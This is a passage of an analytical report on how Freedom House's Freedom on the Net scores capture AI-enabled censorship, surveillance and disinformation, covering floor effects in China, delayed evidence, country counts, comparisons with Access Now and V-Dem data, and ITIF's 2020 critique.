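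The ban is relevant to C2, which covers laws that penalise online activities, particularly if it defines disinformation broadly enough to include legitimate reporting. The arrests fit C3. If the episode makes other journalists avoid stories about the governor, it could also affect B4. The video might count under B5 if it was fake and the gang qualifies as a powerful actor. But a fake video would not justify the arrests, since reporting on an accusation is different from intentionally spreading a falsehood.

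Mexico would not necessarily lose a point for this. India's C3 score rose from 2 to 3 in 2025 because courts had imposed no prison sentences for online expression, even though arrests and short detentions continued. By that standard, two detentions in one state may be too few to lower a national score, even though they clearly show that officials can use an anti-deepfake law against the press.

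## How well does the score track repression that uses AI?

In the most repressive countries, governments could use AI to make censorship and surveillance much more effective without lowering their countries' scores, because of a floor effect. China already has 0, the minimum, on B1 (blocking), B5 (manipulation) and C5 (state surveillance), so better AI tools for these purposes can't lower those scores.

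### The floor effect in China

The seven indicators most relevant to AI (B1, B2, B3, B5, B7, C5 and C6) are worth 34 points. China scored one of those points in 2025, on B7. Its overall score has hardly changed in years. It was 10 in Freedom House's *The Crisis of Social Media* (2019) and 9 in 2024, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar’s internet now as restrictive as China’s*. It was 9 again in 2025. Radio Farda reports that Iran fell to 9 in 2026, level with China and Myanmar.

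China's controls on AI grew during those years. *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023) reports that in February 2023 regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their services. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese app store to comply with local rules. Chinese companies' own chatbots had to apply strict content controls, and they refused to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square. China's score was already so low that it could barely fall further in response.

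The floor hides other changes too. China's and Myanmar's scores did not change in the 2025 edition, although Vesteinsson and Baker report that censorship intensified in both countries during its coverage period. Provincial authorities in China sometimes blocked content on ten times the scale of the national system, and Myanmar passed a law restricting anti-censorship tools.

Freedom House's written reports can describe changes that the score can't show, but its abridged 2025 report on China lists no AI developments. The closest item is an announcement by China's internet regulator that platforms had removed more than a million pieces of content (B2). The platforms probably needed software to remove that much, but Freedom House doesn't discuss how they did it.

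AI surveillance could make people less free in a country that already scores 0 on C5, and the score would not change. Human monitors can read only a fraction of what people post, so AI that reads everything could catch critics who would once have escaped notice. The argument that a zero is correct because people have no freedom left to lose on that indicator is therefore less convincing for surveillance than for website blocking. It is fair for blocking because a blocked website is equally unavailable whether a person or a program put it on the list.

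### A lost point does not identify the technology

Most countries are above the minimum score, so AI can still lower their scores, but it is hard to tell when it has. Funk and colleagues found that B5 fell more on average than any other indicator over the ten years to 2023. ChatGPT and similar chatbots launched only in the last year of that decade, so they can't explain much of the decline.

Vesteinsson and Baker attribute the indicator's 15-year fall mainly to paid commenters, networks of automated accounts and pressure on online media to follow the government's line. For example, fake accounts in Bahrain criticised supporters of protests for political reform in 2011, and the Ethiopian government secretly paid bloggers to write favourable articles in 2014.

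AI has since made such campaigns cheaper. Before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, automated accounts promoted the governing party with messages written by ChatGPT, according to its developer, OpenAI. Paid commenters could have posted similar messages, and B5 covers both. Scores can also improve while AI spreads. Angola's and Zimbabwe's rose slightly in 2025 because government-linked manipulation appeared less common.

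Convincing fakes do not always require AI. Funk and colleagues describe a video from Turkey's 2023 election campaign that spliced clips together to make it look as if a banned Kurdish militant group supported the opposition candidate. In Nigeria in February 2023, an AI-manipulated audio clip appeared to implicate an opposition candidate in plans to rig the vote. B5 could count both fakes in the same way if a powerful actor was behind them.

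Sometimes people dispute whether AI was used at all. In April 2023, Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent official in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that leaked recordings of him disparaging colleagues were machine-generated. Independent researchers determined that at least one was authentic. A scorer who believed him would have counted an authentic recording as synthetic disinformation.

### Evidence that arrives late

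Events after May count toward the next edition's scores. In June 2025, Russia and Belarus began a plan for AI that would reflect "fundamental and traditional values." They also cite these values to justify limiting people's access to the global internet. Vesteinsson and Baker mention the plan in the 2025 edition, but it came too late to affect that year's scores. The next edition came out in October 2026, more than 16 months after the start of its coverage period.

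Evidence can also emerge long after the events. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation based in China and aligned with the Chinese government. The operation had begun misusing Anthropic's Claude models in December 2025, midway through the 2026 edition's coverage period, but the public learned of it more than three months after that period ended and weeks before publication.

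Secret uses of AI are especially likely to come to light too late for the edition covering the period when they happened. If Freedom House takes up the evidence a year later, the events will predate the new coverage period.

### What Freedom House counts outside the score

Freedom House also counts the countries in which particular methods of control occur. Its regular list, the Key Internet Controls, records whether each method occurred in each country. Freedom House tracked nine methods in 2023 and cut the list to six in 2025 for budget reasons. The six are blocked platforms, blocked websites, network disruptions, progovernment commentators, arrests and physical attacks.

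None of the internet controls that Freedom House tracks is specific to AI. The closest is the use of progovernment commentators, which Freedom House found in 47 of 70 countries in 2023 and 48 of 72 in 2025, about two-thirds each time. A government that replaced its paid commentators with chatbots, or used both, could still get a "yes" for this control.

Freedom House has published separate counts for some uses of AI:

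| Edition | What Freedom House counted | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Advanced programmes for monitoring social media | At least 40 of 65 |
| 2023 | Generative AI used to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence public debate | At least 16 of 70 |
| 2023 | Laws that require or encourage platforms to remove political, social or religious speech with machine learning | At least 21 of 70 |

The monitoring systems in the 2019 count can map relationships between users, assign a meaning or attitude to their posts, and infer their past, present or future locations. Freedom House wrote that 89 percent of internet users, or nearly 3 billion people, were "being monitored." This overstates what the count can show, because people who live in a country with a monitoring programme are not necessarily its targets. The 89 percent also seems to refer only to users in the 65 countries, since about 3.8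 billion people were online. Freedom House cites research that put the accuracy of language-processing tools at 70 to 80 percent, so such systems could misread many of the posts they examine.

The 2023 count of generative AI includes uses by people outside government. One example Funk and colleagues give is Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, who was in conflict with the military-backed establishment. He shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing riot police to suggest that Pakistani women supported him. The count therefore covers the use of AI in political disputes generally, not only in repression.

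The count of laws includes indirect requirements, such as deadlines so short that platforms can meet them only with automation. Vietnam gave platforms one day to remove "toxic" content after notification. It takes judgment to decide which deadlines are short enough to count, and Funk and colleagues give the total as 21 countries in their key findings and 22 in the main text. A law may also have little effect. Nigeria introduced a 48-hour deadline in 2022, but Funk and colleagues could not tell how far the authorities had enforced it since the next president was elected.

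All three figures are minimums because Freedom House can count only what someone has documented. Funk and colleagues say 16 is probably an undercount. Many AI companies do not require labels on what their tools produce, so researchers struggle to verify that content is synthetic and to trace who made it.

The counts also don't measure effect, since each country counts once no matter how much AI its government or politicians use. The research firm Graphika linked AI-generated news videos to a campaign that spread Chinese government propaganda to Americans, but the videos were of poor quality and reached few people. A country behind a campaign like this counts the same as one whose campaign reaches millions.

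The main reports for 2025 and 2026 describe individual cases but do not update any of these totals, so there is only one figure for each practice and no trend. Even if Freedom House repeated a count, a higher number could mean either that AI use had spread or that researchers had become better at detecting it.

### How reliable are expert judgments about censorship?

*Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?* (Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler, 2023) tested Freedom House's data against other sources. Fletcher worked for the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, and Hayes-Birchler was a consultant to it. The agency considers how well countries are governed when deciding which to aid. In 2020, it stopped using Freedom on the Net for this and switched to data from Access Now, one of the sources in the study.

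The study concerns the yes-or-no Key Internet Controls, not the score out of 100. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler compared them with two other datasets:

- V-Dem, an academic project, surveys several experts on each country and combines their answers.
- Access Now, a digital rights group, finds possible shutdowns through software and volunteers' reports, then confirms them with local volunteers, internet companies and the media.

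The comparison covered 65 countries from 2016 to 2020, a total of 325 country-years. For each country-year, it looked at whether each of the three sources recorded an internet shutdown and whether each recorded a block on social media. All three sources agreed in 64 percent of cases on shutdowns and 58 percent on social media blocks.

The table compares only Freedom House and Access Now. The numbers of country-years are calculated from the study's percentages.

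| | Internet shutdowns | Social media blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Both recorded it | 49 | 34 |
| Neither recorded it | 228 | 206 |
| Only Freedom House recorded it | 39 | 76 |
| Only Access Now recorded it | 9 | 9 |

Freedom House and Access Now agreed in 85 percent of cases on shutdowns and 74 percent on social media. When they disagreed, Freedom House had usually recorded censorship and Access Now had not. This pattern remained when Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler matched the months exactly for one year, so Freedom House's different coverage period did not explain it.

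No complete list of real shutdowns exists, so researchers checked some of the disputed cases against other sources. Some of the shutdowns that Access Now had missed were real, such as social media blocks in Kazakhstan in 2019 and the United Arab Emirates in 2020. Other cases were doubtful. Only Freedom House recorded shutdowns in Zambia in 2016 and 2020, and the evidence did not show whether these were deliberate or caused by technical failures. Only Freedom House recorded a shutdown in the Philippines in 2020, when the government had shut down a major broadcaster and phone communications but apparently not the internet.

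Some disagreements came from different definitions of social media. Freedom House included Telegram and Medium, while other sources may treat Telegram as a messaging app and Medium as a news site.

Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler conclude that remote measurement checked by people is less likely than expert coding to report censorship that did not happen, but more likely to miss censorship that did. The difference matters most in very repressive places. Freedom House and V-Dem both recorded 30 shutdowns that Access Now did not, and 20 of these were in North Africa, the Middle East or Central Asia, where journalists and volunteers may have been unable to confirm them.

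V-Dem was the only source to record a shutdown in 63 country-years, even though it surveys several experts per country. It recorded one in Venezuela in 2019, although news reports described only blocks on social media. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler suggest that some experts may have been responding to a country's general level of freedom. Freedom House's scorers could make the same mistake with AI, for instance by readily believing a report of AI surveillance because the government is known to be repressive. Their study did not test this, and its data predate the 2025 change in who sets the scores.

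Few outside tests of Freedom House's data existed when Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler published their study. They searched the literature up to January 2022 and found only two works that compared any two of their four datasets, which included Freedom House's and the OpenNet Initiative's. Neither comparison included Freedom House's. To test the AI-related scores directly, two teams could score the same countries separately and check how often they gave the same points on B5 or C5.

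### What network tests can and cannot detect

Network tests check whether people can reach particular websites and services. The OpenNet Initiative, for example, had volunteers run software that tried to open a list of pages likely to be censored, and researchers reviewed the results. A test like this could show that a country had blocked a chatbot's website. It could also detect pages that an AI filter had blocked, but it would not show whether software or an official had chosen them.

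Most of the other AI practices leave no trace in such a test:

- If a platform's software deletes a post, the platform itself still loads normally.
- If a chatbot refuses a question about Tiananmen Square, the connection is working properly.
- A website full of synthetic disinformation opens like any other.
- Police can use AI to analyse public posts without interfering with anyone's connection.

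Encryption has made this gap more important. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler explain that governments have difficulty blocking one page of an encrypted site without blocking the whole site. A government that doesn't want to block all of YouTube can instead order the company to remove a video, and a network test won't register the removal.

Other technical tests could cover part of the gap. Researchers can ask different chatbots the same sensitive questions, or check repeatedly whether posts have disappeared. Surveillance is harder to test from outside, so C5 scores depend heavily on documents, leaks and investigations.

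### The 2020 critique

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, published a broad attack on the index in 2020. ITIF's *Freedom Is Not Free License* calls the index more polemic than analysis and objects in particular to how the index treats the United States, which had scored 77 the year before.

ITIF complained that Freedom House did not explain how many abuses count as a lot, or how one country's number compares with another's, and that complaint still holds. Freedom House publishes its questions, subquestions and indicator scores, along with sources for the events it cites. But the checklist has no thresholds, so a reader can't work out how many AI-generated smear videos would lower B5 from 2 to 1. The shorter country reports since 2025 have made the scoring even harder to work out.

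ITIF also objected that Freedom House mixed past abuses with current ones by citing prosecutions from 2015 or earlier under a US computer fraud law. Under the published method, a law still in force can count toward C2, and old prosecutions can show how prosecutors might use it, which partly answers the objection. But those prosecutions would be poor evidence for a low score on C3, which covers the penalties people actually suffer. ITIF doesn't link them to an indicator, so it is unclear whether they lowered the US score.

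A third objection was that the United States lost points for the actions of others. It scored 2 out of 4 on B5 and 1 out of 3 on C8 (cyberattacks), partly because of foreign disinformation and hacking. ITIF thought Russia, as the perpetrator, should lose the points. But the index rates the conditions that users face, so Freedom House was applying its own rules. The objection is still relevant to AI, because a country's B5 score can fall if a foreign government floods it with synthetic disinformation, even if its own government has done nothing.

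The 2025 wording of questions C2 and C3 addresses one of ITIF's complaints. ITIF quoted them as asking whether laws penalise "online activities" and whether people are penalised for them, which could seem to include hacking or sharing child abuse images. In the 2025 edition, Freedom House specifies "particularly those that are protected under international human rights standards." This puts the emphasis on protected activities, though "particularly" leaves some room for others.

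Several of ITIF's objections are disagreements about values. ITIF disputed that limited competition between broadband providers, or the repeal of net neutrality rules, made Americans less free. Freedom House's method can't settle such questions, because choosing what to measure depends on a view of what freedom requires.

People can also disagree about whether some AI surveillance is legitimate. ITIF thinks the US government should be able, with oversight, to monitor people's social media accounts before granting them visas. Freedom House opposes blanket reviews of applicants' accounts, and its 2019 discussion of advanced monitoring included US agencies. Someone who agrees with ITIF could accept every fact behind the count of 40 countries and still consider some of the monitoring programmes legitimate.
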